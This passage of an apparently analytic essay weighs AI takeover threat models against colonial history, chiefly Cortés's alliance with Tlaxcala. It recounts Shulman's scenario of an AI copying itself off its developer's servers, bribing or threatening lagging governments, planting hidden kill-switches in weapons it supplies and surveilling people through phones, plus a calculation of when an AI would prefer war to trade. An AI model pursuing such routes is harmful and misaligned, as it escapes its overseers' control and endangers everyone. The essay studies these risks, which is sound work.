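Growth in the AI industry could also offset much of the labour that automation saves. Suppose 20 million people now keep AI running, and machines take over all of their work except the 1% that no machine can do. The same amount of AI would then need only 200,000 people, but if the industry meanwhile grew a hundredfold, it would need 20 million again.

Cotra accepts that the final step might require humanoid robots or something more exotic. But she thinks specialised machines could greatly reduce the number of people needed before then, so she wants to track all kinds of automation. Lee thinks the number of humanoids is the better sign. If robots improved quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would infer that people were still essential.

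### How many people AI would need

AI might be able to manage with unskilled workers long before it could manage with none. Cotra suggested a milestone at which people wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Because the AI would supply the expertise, it could use almost anyone with working hands and would no longer depend on experienced fab workers. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped that people wouldn't put up with it.

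Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people AI would need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots and filled the remaining gaps. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, mainly because the work is so widely scattered, though he later said he didn't know whether the figure was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

The number of human workers an AI needs matters because it could perhaps find or coerce a few thousand people in secret, but not tens of millions. The number also affects how much leverage each worker would have.

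Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the AI that exists today, and Lee agreed. Nobody has made a careful count, and she would like someone to work out which tasks people and machines do at every stage, from mining to power generation. Published figures at least make her guess look reasonable. TSMC alone has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. The SEMI Foundation, a chip-industry training and recruitment group, estimates that the industry will need about 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030.

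Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that each chip job in the United States supports 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the economy. If the same ratio held worldwide, 2.6 million chip workers would correspond to about 17 million jobs in all. This figure is very rough. It includes people who make chips for phones and cars, and staff at the shops and restaurants where chip workers spend their wages, but it leaves out most of the people who run power stations and data centres.

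### A possible shortcut through biology

Lee's arguments about hands, repairs and factories all assume that AI would rely on robots. Cotra thinks it might instead use very small machines that copy themselves, possibly based on biology. Very intelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop such machines. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

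Machines like these would avoid the problem of scaling up factories. With enough energy and raw materials, one gram of them doubling in weight every day would grow to about a tonne in 20 days. Living cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible. But no known cell can run an AI model or build a power station, and nobody knows how long it would take to design one that could.

People who worry about AI takeover disagree widely about how soon AI could do without human workers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at one extreme, with a vastly superhuman AI that appears rather suddenly and could invent the necessary technology almost at once. Others expect AI to go through slower stages first. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said she found it hard to be confident that AI was very unlikely to replace workers through such technology. Lee thinks sufficiently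 intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but might need a different kind of technology that took decades to develop. In Cotra's version, people might still do some of the early laboratory work.

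## The view that AI would win by recruiting human factions

An AI's need for human labour might not stop it from taking power if enough people worked or fought for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this case in a 2020 essay on Cortés and two other conquerors. He argued that small forces had won empires by recruiting allies as they went.

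### The claim Kokotajlo was answering

Kokotajlo had often heard the argument that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Because it would start in a laboratory with little money and no army, the argument went, it would need godlike intelligence or weapons. In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo called this the "China Argument". It holds that China is far more capable than any one person but can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any person to take over.

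Estimates of the risk of AI takeover depend partly on whether this view is right. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that a misaligned AI would go on to take over the world if it had escaped, was seeking power and had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Kokotajlo thought this estimate was too low.

His other two conquerors were Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage at a meeting, and later captured the capital with the help of Inca generals. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of local allies, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

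Kokotajlo thinks these men won because they had somewhat better technology and were better at strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans' real advantage was experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés.

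### How each victory brings allies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better Schelling point than they do, meaning an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight.

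A commenter on the talk compared conquest to an epidemic. Once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, how far the conquest spreads may depend more on the number of people to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, and gave up his earlier idea that better technology and experience multiply an army's strength by a fixed amount.

A made-up example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a force can beat an army $a$ times its own size. A share $r$ of the beaten army then joins it, and it loses a share $\ell$ of its own troops in the battle. If it always fights the largest army it can beat, then

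$$\text{size after a victory} = \text{size before} \times (1 + ar - \ell)$$

The force grows whenever $ar$ is greater than $\ell$. If it can beat armies three times its size ($a = 3$) and loses 30% of its troops each time ($\ell = 0.3$), it grows as long as more than a tenth of the beaten soldiers join ($r > 0.1$). If half of them join and it loses nobody, it becomes two and a half times as large with each victory, and 11 victories would turn 1,000 soldiers into more than 20 million. If nobody joined, a force that started with 1,000 soldiers could never beat an army of more than 3,000.

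The example assumes that recruits fight as well as the original troops and that enemies come one at a time. Two armies of 2,000 that joined forces at the start would stop the conqueror, so this way of winning depends on the other side staying divided. The conquerors were divided too, since Cortés had to fight Spaniards sent to arrest him and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another and won, but he has no firm answer. He suggests that the Spaniards' cunning was part of the reason, and that they must have been united in the ways that mattered.

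Another commenter asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next easier. Kokotajlo replied that communication gets harder as an empire grows, and that its people have less reason to stay united once their enemies are weak and far away. An AI would have less trouble with communication, because its copies could speak every language and exchange messages in seconds. It might still struggle to keep its human allies united after they had beaten their common enemy.

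On this account, an ally that wants the conqueror to win has reason to use its leverage to get better terms, but little reason to stop the war. Tlaxcala could probably have finished Cortés off in July 1520 by closing its border, but it wanted the Mexica beaten.

In Kokotajlo's version for AI, people with AI advisers fight a war against people without them and win. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He thinks this might take no new physical technology, only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda.

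### Shulman's version

Carl Shulman made the same comparison to the conquest of Mexico on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks discontented factions could ally with an AI, as groups that resented the Aztec empire allied with the Spaniards. Recruiting such factions would suit an AI that acted before people had built the robots it needed, perhaps because it risked being discovered or replaced by a newer model.

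Such an AI could copy itself out of its developer's computers and approach countries behind in the AI race. Shulman's examples include North Korea, Russia and China. The AI would ask for workers, buildings and data centres under its own control, and offer technology that would let the country catch up. To win trust, it could immediately hand over something obviously valuable. It could also point out that the leading powers would pull further ahead if the country refused, or that another government might take the deal.

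The AI could threaten those who refused. Shulman thinks a sufficiently capable AI could develop biological weapons that would put it on a level with the nuclear powers, so governments might hesitate to destroy its data centres. It could also offer to protect those who surrendered, or threaten to kill individual leaders. He concludes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that human factions, each looking after its own interests, could plausibly do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

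He adds that an AI needs fewer allies if it can make each of them stronger. He roughly recalls that in the first clashes of the two Iraq wars, American forces destroyed about a hundred times as much as they lost, largely because their weapons were accurate. AI could improve aiming and piloting further, and might find hidden missile submarines by interpreting sensor data better. With that help, a few allied factions might soon be too dangerous to attack, and the AI could build up its industry on their territory.

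If AI made each soldier ten times as effective, a country with 100,000 troops could be as effective as an army of a million, so many more countries would be strong enough to serve as the AI's ally. The AI could choose among them, which would weaken the position of any one ally. But once it had put its factories and data centres in one country, it would depend heavily on that country's government until it could defend those sites itself.

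### Whether disease did the work

After Kokotajlo published his essay, Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease, rather than technology or cunning, had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies too, that the empires would still have hugely outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people, and that disease had not helped Afonso. Barnett thought a society that lost 90% of its people would lose far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command would collapse. Kokotajlo added the caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption".

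Kokotajlo then wrote down his predictions in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (2020) before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests. He was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. After reading the history, he put the chance at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, mainly because Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived and lost control only after his own men carried out a massacre.

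That overstates what Cortés achieved by holding one ruler hostage. He failed to conquer the Aztecs before the smallpox epidemic and succeeded after it. But Tlaxcala allied with him a year before the epidemic and took him back after his defeat, so disease can't explain how he got his most important ally, though it may well have helped him win the war that followed.

Kokotajlo eventually read three books by historians and withdrew the caveat. He wrote in his review that the essay had "held up very well" and that the criticism about disease seemed to be wrong. His scores for his predictions were more mixed. He had expected to find that the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, but marked this "unclear", and their intelligence about Cortés was much better than he had thought. The case for an advantage in experience is stronger in Peru. According to the history he read, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before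 setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

### Whether the Spaniards really ruled

Other critics, commenting on Kokotajlo's posts, questioned whether these were conquests at all. They pointed out that the Spaniards at first left most native power structures in place. Because the Spaniards didn't speak the local languages, they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Direct control took a long time, and one commenter dated the end of the last native rebellion in Mexico to 1933. Another argued that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down two young and unpopular empires with local help, and had much less success against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture.

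Kokotajlo answered that people are conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst effects take another century to arrive. This is a reasonable standard for an AI takeover, where the main worry is an irreversible loss of control. But the critics' point still matters to the question of allies, because rulers who need local elites to collect taxes and keep order have to leave them some power, which the elites can use to bargain.

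An AI might not need local elites for long. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, reminded Shulman that poorly armed fighters had outlasted American forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but couldn't watch everyone. An AI, he said, could follow individuals through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. If so, an AI could control people far more closely than the Spaniards did, though it would still need people or robots to act on what it learned.

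### Whether governments would refuse

Patel also doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such an offer. Shulman shared the hope but didn't want to rely on it, because an AI could combine bribes, threats and arguments, and negotiate better than any human politician. It could also tell its helpers, perhaps truthfully, that treating them well afterwards would take few of its resources.

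Patel's objection has some force, because governments today know more than Cortés's allies did. Tlaxcala had no way to look up what had happened to the peoples of the Caribbean, but any government can read about the conquest of Mexico, and about AI takeover. But the AI needs only one government to accept. If it approached ten, and each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 65%. Governments wouldn't decide independently, though. They could agree to refuse, and if one accepted anyway, the others could attack it or cut it off before the AI's help made it too strong.

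### What this means for potential allies

A government that refused to help an AI would achieve little if copies and robots would replace allies, because the AI could do the same work without it. If Kokotajlo and Shulman are right that AI would win by recruiting human factions, refusal could stop a takeover, but only if enough factions refused. Each faction might prefer that everyone refuse, yet still accept the AI's offer for fear that a rival would accept first.

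The two views could also describe successive stages of the same takeover. An AI might recruit a country to build its first robots and then rely on the robots instead. The ally would have the most leverage before it handed over the workers and factories, so it would do best to demand compensation early, like the townspeople who accepted only gold from Cortés.

A faction that helped an AI might find its payment harder to keep than gold. Shulman warns that AI systems could build hidden weaknesses into the machines and software they design. If a government accepted advanced weapons in return for its help, the AI might be able to switch them off, and the government would probably learn this only after the AI no longer needed its help.

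## What allies did for conquerors and which tasks AI could take over

Conquerors needed local help with many jobs, and AI could take over some of them much sooner than others. Interpreting needs only software, but carrying supplies needs a machine that can lift things, and a king's signature is useful only because people accept him as king.

Large empires were always short of people to do these jobs. Burbank and Cooper (2011) argue in *The Persistence of Empires* that rulers could not govern distant territories by themselves. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, quotes the same two historians as writing that rulers "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors". An AI that could copy itself would have enough tax collectors, as long as the copies could do the job from a computer.

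### Fighting

In a letter reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, Cortés says that more than 80,000 men, nearly all of them allies, crossed a gap in the causeway during one assault on Tenochtitlan. He was probably guessing at the number. In Guatemala, allied soldiers from central Mexico sometimes went on campaign without any Spaniards, according to *The Guatemalan conquest* (Solares, 2019).

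Replacing these soldiers would take robots as well as software. Drones already do part of a soldier's work, such as watching a road or hitting a vehicle. Holding a city is much harder because someone has to search houses, guard prisoners and stand at checkpoints for months. The humanoid robots that might do this are only now starting work on factory lines. An AI could manage with fewer soldiers than Cortés did if it made each one more effective, as Shulman argues, but for now it would still need some.

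### Carrying, building and feeding

Mexico had no draft animals or wheeled vehicles, as HistoryNet notes, so Cortés needed porters from his first march inland. Towns along the route fed his men.

The allies' biggest job came in 1521, when Cortés wanted warships on the lake. *Masters of the Land* (Fabian, 2024) describes a column of about 30,000 native people, 20,000 of them warriors, that took the ships' timbers more than 60 miles from Tlaxcala to Texcoco. One Tlaxcalan lord took offence when the Spaniards moved him from the front of the column to the rear, and he gave way only after some persuasion.

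The allies then dug a canal to float the ships to the lake. It was 12 feet wide, 12 feet deep and about 9,100 feet long. Fabian puts the workforce at 40,000 over seven weeks. In the letter reproduced in Fitch (2004), *Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, Cortés reports more than 8,000 workers a day for fifty days. Both could be right if people took turns of about ten days each. Two early chroniclers give 400,000 workers, perhaps because they mistook days of work for people. If the canal took 400,000 days of work, Cortés's 900 or so Spaniards would have needed well over a year to dig it themselves.

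Today a single excavator moving 100 cubic metres an hour could dig the same volume in about 15 days of non-stop work. Machines already do most of the physical work that allies once did for armies. An AI would have to replace the people who drive, fuel and repair the machines, who are far fewer than the labourers were but more skilled.

The canal also took skill. Martín López, a Spanish shipwright, oversaw the building of the ships, but Fabian gives most of the credit for the project to the peoples of the valley, who had long experience building dams, aqueducts and sluice gates. AI could supply much of this kind of knowledge itself, because engineers have written so much of it down. It would have more trouble with the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks chip factories depend on.

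During the siege, the lake towns that had joined Cortés built barracks for his men along the causeway, because the rainy season had begun and the Spaniards had only a few poor huts. According to the letter in Fitch, the towns used bricks and timber from houses in the city, and also brought fish and cherries. Instead of food and barracks, an AI needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, nearly all of which people still provide.

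### Guiding and interpreting

Cortés had many porters, but at first only one person who could talk to the Mexica for him. Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Doña Marina, grew up speaking Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico. She was enslaved as a child and ended up among the Maya, whose language she learned. In 1519 the Maya town of Potonchán lost a battle to Cortés and gave him twenty enslaved women, including Malintzin.

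Cortés already had a Spaniard who spoke Maya, Gerónimo de Aguilar. So Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, Aguilar spoke Maya to Malintzin, and Malintzin spoke Nahuatl to Moctezuma's envoys. The answers came back the same way. When the expedition met the Totonacs, a coastal people whose language neither interpreter knew, Malintzin had to find people there who spoke Nahuatl, which lengthened the chain.

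Malintzin, Cortés's interpreter, did more than translate. She seems to have understood the formal speech of Nahua nobles, which even native speakers of Nahuatl had to learn, and she helped negotiate the alliance with Tlaxcala. In one story, a noblewoman in the city of Cholula told her about a planned ambush, and she warned Cortés, whose men then massacred the Cholulans. Several historians suspect that Cortés invented the plot to justify the massacre.

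Malintzin met most of the conditions for leverage. Cortés needed her, had nobody to replace her and couldn't have told if she mistranslated. But she was an enslaved woman in an army camp, and refusing to interpret would have been dangerous. Cortés's secretary later wrote that Cortés had promised her "more than liberty" for her help, so Cortés probably understood how much he depended on her.

An AI would have very little use for an interpreter like Malintzin. Current models can translate between all the major languages, and each copy could handle a different conversation. They can also read maps and satellite pictures and use them to plan a campaign. Local people might still know things that nobody has written down, such as which commanders hate each other, though an AI that could read the commanders' messages might learn that too.

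### Lawful authority

The Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, was among the rulers the East India Company defeated at Buxar. The next year, he granted the Company the right to tax Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*, an article on the grant, points out that he controlled none of the three. Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s, and the Marathas, another Indian power, had occupied Orissa. The emperor nevertheless made the grant as a "free gift".

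The grant let the Company present itself as the emperor's revenue collector rather than as an invader. Bührer and colleagues explain that colonial officials often wanted documents like this because they had to justify their conquests to the people they ruled, to rival powers and to their own governments. The officials frequently used force to get local representatives to declare their consent.

Software and robots can't replace an ally as a source of lawful authority, because authority is lawful only if people accept it. An AI can't own a building or sign a contract in its own name. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that even opening a bank account requires a physical person. An AI could try to pass as a person, though models still had trouble with identity checks in 2025.

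Still, an AI might need only a few people to give it legal authority. Shah Alam's grant was useful even though he had just lost a war and had no power in the provinces he gave away. An AI might likewise get by with one recognised official who was frightened or easy to bribe. It would need that official only while it relied on other people, since machines under its control would obey it without a lawful order. Similarly, it would need someone to unlock the data centre while people guarded it, but not after its own machines had taken over the building.

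### Collecting tribute and keeping order

After the conquest of Mexico, the Spaniards left most local government to native lords, including some who had fought against them. The historian Charles Gibson, whom Marshall quotes in *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, thought this suited the Spaniards very well. By the mid-sixteenth century, native government "maintained itself without expense to the royal treasury", kept order, handled tribute and needed only a few Spanish officials.

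The arrangement was cheap but risky. Burbank and Cooper call intermediaries "essential but dangerous", because local elites had their own followers and could act independently. A French administrator in rural Africa, even one who might think of himself as a king, depended on chiefs, guards and translators who all sought some advantage of their own. Sending people from home was risky too. They knew little about the society they governed, and in the British and Spanish Americas the settlers eventually broke away. The Ottoman sultans tried a third method. They took boys from Christian villages in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them in the palace to run the government and the army, so that they were loyal only to the sultan.

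Copies of an AI would suit a ruler better than any of these officials. They would have no relatives or home village to favour, and they would know a lot about local society from the start. They could also do the paperwork, since most tax records and official letters are already on computers. The main danger would be that copies far from the centre might develop aims of their own, a problem empires also faced with settlers.

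Chiefs had supplied colonial states with information as well as taxes. When those states replaced chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century, they lost touch with the people they ruled, which Bührer and colleagues count among the main causes of decolonisation. An AI that could listen through everyone's phone would need informers less, but it would still need some way to punish people who disobeyed. Shulman mentions a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which people carry devices that an AI could use to kill them remotely. But someone would first have to make the devices and force people to carry them.

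### Labour

The Spanish Crown couldn't afford to conquer the Americas with professional armies, so it relied on private expeditions and let the conquerors live off the people they conquered. Under the encomienda system, a colonist received the right to labour and tribute from particular native communities, and in return was supposed to protect them and teach them Christianity. Abad and Maurer (2021), in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*, write that Cortés had seen the system's cruelty in the Caribbean and at first opposed it in Mexico. He soon gave in to his soldiers' demands and later became a keen defender of the system.

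An AI would want labour for a different purpose, mainly to maintain and expand its hardware.

| Task | What could replace human allies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting, finding routes, planning | Software alone | Mostly possible |
| Keeping records, assessing taxes, writing orders | Software alone | Mostly possible where the records are on computers |
| Fighting and holding ground | Software with robots | Drones can strike, but people do most of the searching and guarding |
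| Hauling and digging | Software with robots | Machines do the heavy work, and people operate most of them |
| Maintaining power stations, data centres and factories | Software with robots | Robots do some inspections, and people do nearly all the repairs |
| Seizing goods and arresting people | Software with robots | Barely possible |
| Giving lawful orders and signing contracts | Only people | Needs a person, or a convincing false identity |
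| Getting into sites that people guard | Only people | Needs someone with access |

These ratings are judgements. The software ratings fit METR's finding that agents can complete some weeks-long tasks. The robot ratings reflect that trials in chip factories are still at an early stage, and they could change quickly if the trials go well.

Cortés had thousands of porters but only one Malintzin, who interpreted for him. An AI could have as many interpreters as its chips could run, but it would lack people to carry and repair things. Rare knowledge would therefore give an ally much less leverage than it used to. A repair worker might have more leverage than a professor of languages, at least until robots could do repairs.

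### Whether an AI would want living subjects

A conqueror who needed no allies would still have had a reason to keep most of the population alive. Patel, who credited the idea to Shulman, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of a conquered region's value is its population, so an invader who killed everyone would destroy much of what he came for. Columbus similarly wrote in 1505, in a passage that Abad and Maurer quote, that the Indians of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, "were and are its very wealth", because they farmed the land and dug the gold. An AI whose robots could farm and dig would not have this reason to spare people.

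Being valuable did not protect the people of Hispaniola, however. The colonists treated them so brutally that Abad and Maurer call the result a genocide. In Nicaragua, ships' records indicate that slavers carried off at least 99,000 people between 1530 and 1536. A survey in about 1548 found no more than about 58,000 people in the households that paid tribute there. Colonists probably treated people this way partly because each colonist kept the profit from overworking them, while the loss of population hurt all the colonists. An AI that controlled a whole territory would bear the full loss itself, so it might take more care to keep people alive for as long as it needed their labour.

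Over the following centuries, the need for labour did help the survivors' descendants. Workers became scarce, and it became easier for them to leave for a town or another employer. Abad and Maurer argue that this helped weaken forced labour on the mainland, and that wage labour was the most common arrangement by the time the Spanish empire collapsed in the early nineteenth century. Scarcity can also have the opposite effect, because employers gain more from forcing people to work when wages are high. If robots worked very cheaply, an AI would have little reason to force people to work, but people would also gain little by threatening to stop working.

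Say a farming family grows ten sacks of maize a year, eats six and hands over four. A conqueror who drives the family out loses four sacks. Now suppose robots could grow the same ten sacks, and running them used up the value of three. An AI that owned the robots would have seven sacks left over, three more than it would get by letting the family stay. It would therefore gain from driving the family out, even though the family was as productive as ever. The closest human precedent is settler colonialism, in which the newcomers wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it.

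Shulman's answer to Patel was "That depends", because fighting can harm the attacker too. He compared it to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that attacks its neighbour might remove one rival out of many, but it might also die, and the lions that stayed out of the fight would benefit. He was thinking mainly of several competing AI factions, but even a single AI might prefer trade to war with humanity, because it might lose, and a war could destroy its chips and power stations. Killing most people would also leave it with fewer workers to build its robots.

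How long this would protect people depends on how strong the AI became. If an AI would win a war with probability $p$, victory is worth $V$ and the fighting would cost it $C$, then it does better by trading when

$$\text{value of trade} > pV - C$$

Suppose victory in a war is worth 100 to an AI. If it has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 20 in the fighting whether or not it won, it can expect to gain 40 from war, so it would prefer trade worth 50. If its chance of winning later rose to 95% and its losses from fighting fell to 5, it could expect to gain 90 and would prefer war to the same trade. An AI that foresaw this might trade peacefully for years while it built up its strength.

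By then, the AI would spare people only if its goals gave it some reason to. Shulman thinks that keeping humanity alive would take little of an AI's resources, so even a weak preference for it might be enough. In the maize example, an AI with a million fields could leave a thousand of them to families and give up 3,000 of the seven million sacks it would otherwise have left over each year.

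## What Tlaxcala and other Mesoamerican allies gained and lost

Two writers on AI disagree about whether the Spaniards kept their promises to their native allies. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties with them. The economist James Miller says the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. He infers that an AI might also keep its promises to human helpers if it wanted a reputation for treating its friends well, but he warns that it might want a reputation for doing terrible things to its enemies too. Neither writer says which promises he means. Tlaxcala is the best test of both claims, because its leaders spent the rest of the sixteenth century asking for rewards and left many records of what they got.

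### What Tlaxcala asked for in 1520

Historians disagree about when Tlaxcala and the Spaniards became allies. Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, dates the pact to September 1519, just after their first battles. Vázquez Morales (2020), in *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca*, thinks a real alliance was possible only in the summer of 1520, when each side knew what it could get from the other. By then Tlaxcala was in a far stronger position. Cortés had lost most of his army, and, according to Memórica's *De Tlaxcala a Xochimilco*, some of his men wanted to retreat to the coast, fearing their allies would turn on them.

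Tlaxcala also had an offer from Cuitláhuac, the new Mexica ruler, who proposed that the two peoples forget their quarrels and destroy the Spaniards together. In return, Tlaxcala would get the salt, cloth and gold it had gone without for years. Its council refused after a fierce argument. Maxixcatzin, one of Tlaxcala's four rulers, said that the Mexica would break the peace as soon as the Spaniards were dead. Tlaxcala had to choose between the Mexica, whom it had fought for generations, and the Spaniards, whom it had known for ten months, and either might turn on it after a victory.

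It is less clear what Cortés offered. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan historian who wrote near the end of the century, says that Cortés promised Tlaxcala's rulers a share of everything he conquered, above all the neighbouring towns of Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeyacac. Juárez calls this promise "supposed". Tlaxcala was still asking the king for favours when Muñoz Camargo wrote, so he had a motive to exaggerate what it was owed. But the story is believable, because Cortés badly needed help and could promise land he had yet to conquer without giving up anything he already held. If Cortés did make the promise, he or his successors broke it, since Tlaxcala never got the three towns.

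The campaign also made Tlaxcala safer immediately, whatever the Spaniards did after the war. A strong Mexica garrison had moved into Tepeyacac, near Tlaxcala's border, and Vázquez Morales reports that Tlaxcala's rulers pressed Cortés to attack there first. Muñoz Camargo has them compare the plan to cutting the roots of a tree, because Tenochtitlan would have no help once its weaker subjects had fallen.

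Each side later stressed what it had given the other. Cossich Vielman and Jaramillo Arango (2020), in *El regreso del ejército aliado a Tlaxcala relatado por sus protagonistas*, compare Cortés's letter of October 1520 with the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted history that Tlaxcala's leaders later commissioned. Cortés dwells on the gold and jewels he had to hand over. Bernal Díaz, whom Juárez quotes, also remembered having to pay for food. The Lienzo shows a Tlaxcalan lord counting on his fingers the supplies he is providing, and Cortés giving him a captured Mexica war banner.

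### What Tlaxcala got

Tlaxcala's main rewards came from the Spanish Crown rather than from Cortés, and the first took fourteen years. Five Tlaxcalan nobles lived in Spain between 1527 and 1530, according to Díaz Serrano's *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (2012). They asked for rewards, and the empress wrote to the high court in Mexico City to find out who they were and what they had done for Spain. They received nothing at the time, perhaps because one of the nobles died and the others went home.

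A second embassy sailed in 1534 under Diego Maxixcatzin, the governor of Tlaxcala. The Spaniards had just founded the town of Puebla less than 35 kilometres to the south, and Tlaxcala's nobles feared that settlers would soon interfere in their government (Herrera Valdez 2015, *Origen y significado del escudo de Tlaxcala*). The embassy succeeded. In March 1535 the emperor, Charles V, promised that neither he nor his successors would ever give Tlaxcala away. In April he named it a "loyal" city and granted it a coat of arms, with a fine of 10,000 maravedís for anyone who obstructed its use. Puebla did not receive a coat of arms until 1538.

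The promise of March 1535 was the more valuable of the two. It meant that Tlaxcala would answer to the king and his viceroy, and that no colonist could hold it in encomienda and claim its labour and tribute. The Crown renewed the promise in 1541, after what was probably a third embassy.

Tlaxcala also kept its own government. In *La República de Los Indios*, Ocon describes Tlaxcala's Spanish-style town council as largely the old native council under a new name. The four hereditary rulers sat on it beside elected officials. This is weaker evidence that the alliance benefited Tlaxcala, because the Spaniards left most local government to native lords anyway. Ocon also points out that former Mexica enemies became prominent members of the new nobility.

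Tlaxcala's nobles gained more than its commoners. Marshall describes one noble family, the Salazars, who for generations used their Tlaxcalan ancestry to win university degrees and Church careers. In his 1953 lecture *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, Gibson had the impression that Tlaxcala's leaders sometimes almost exploited the Spaniards, rather than the reverse, but he added that this did not apply to the common people.

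Tlaxcala won its last important concession of the century in 1591. The viceroy wanted farmers to settle among the Chichimecas, the mostly nomadic northern peoples whom the Spaniards had fought for decades. Each of the four parts of Tlaxcala agreed to send 100 families, but they demanded and got a charter of rights before anyone left, according to Indigenous Mexico's *The Tlaxcalan Migrations to Northern Mexico*. The charter extended Tlaxcala's privileges to the new colonies and freed the settlers from tribute. About 900 people set out in four groups between 6 and 9 June. They were to teach the local people to farm, weave and build, and to help convert them to Christianity. Tlaxcalan colonists elsewhere went as far as Texas and Honduras. Martínez Baracs (1993) writes that Tlaxcalans saw themselves as conquerors and other native peoples as the conquered.

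### What Tlaxcala lost

Cortés reported that when Tlaxcala's leaders first made peace with him, they said they had put up with the Mexica blockade rather than be subject to anyone (American Historical Association, *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief*). By that standard, Tlaxcala lost what it valued most, because it ended the war subject to a foreign king.

Tlaxcala also paid him tribute. On paper it was exempt, but Gibson found that the exemption never took effect and that Tlaxcalans paid every year from 1521. Another privilege excused them from forced labour outside their province, but they still had to do such work, including helping to build the cathedral in Puebla, the town whose founding had prompted their embassy to Spain. Gibson concluded that many of the other privileges were merely honorary, and that officials ignored some of them or respected them only briefly.

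Service in the war did not protect Tlaxcalans who kept their old religion. From 1527 Franciscan friars led a violent campaign against it, in which several native priests and nobles died. Díaz Serrano notes that some of the dead had distinguished themselves fighting beside the Spaniards against the Mexica a few years earlier.

Epidemics killed people in Tlaxcala, as elsewhere, and weakened its position. The deaths are not evidence of betrayal, because nobody had promised to prevent them. Around 1550, as Gibson describes it, the province still had many native people and few Spaniards, and its council could protect its independence. By the end of the century there were far fewer native people, and many more Spaniards and mestizos (people of mixed descent). Officials granted them land in Tlaxcala despite royal orders, and their cattle damaged the crops. Commoners could no longer pay what they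 owed their nobles, and the council could not pay the royal tribute, which had risen. The authorities imprisoned council officials, and the government stopped working for many months. By the early seventeenth century the governors were mestizos, and many were not from Tlaxcala.

Tlaxcala survived as a political unit. Martínez Baracs concludes in *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700* (1998) that its privileges helped it keep its government and most of its territory, though they did not spare it the general fate of native communities. When the Crown reorganised its provinces in the late eighteenth century, Tlaxcala avoided absorption by the much richer Puebla. The borders of the modern Mexican state of Tlaxcala are still close to those it had before the conquest, according to Rendón Garcini in *Breve historia de Tlaxcala*.

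### Bargaining by petition

After 1521 Tlaxcala could no longer threaten to leave the war, so it had to persuade the Crown to reward help it had already given. Gibson found that the Crown granted nearly all of Tlaxcala's privileges in response to detailed petitions.

The council's minutes for 17 June 1552, which Marshall quotes, show how much work this took. The council discussed sending another delegation to tell the emperor about Tlaxcala's troubles. The city could not afford the travel and lawyers, so everyone in Tlaxcala would have to contribute. Three officials would ask the viceroy for permission. Two councillors would choose artists to paint Cortés's arrival and the war, though the council hadn't yet decided whether the painting would be on cloth or bark paper. Marshall connects the decision to have these events painted with the Lienzo de Tlaxcala.

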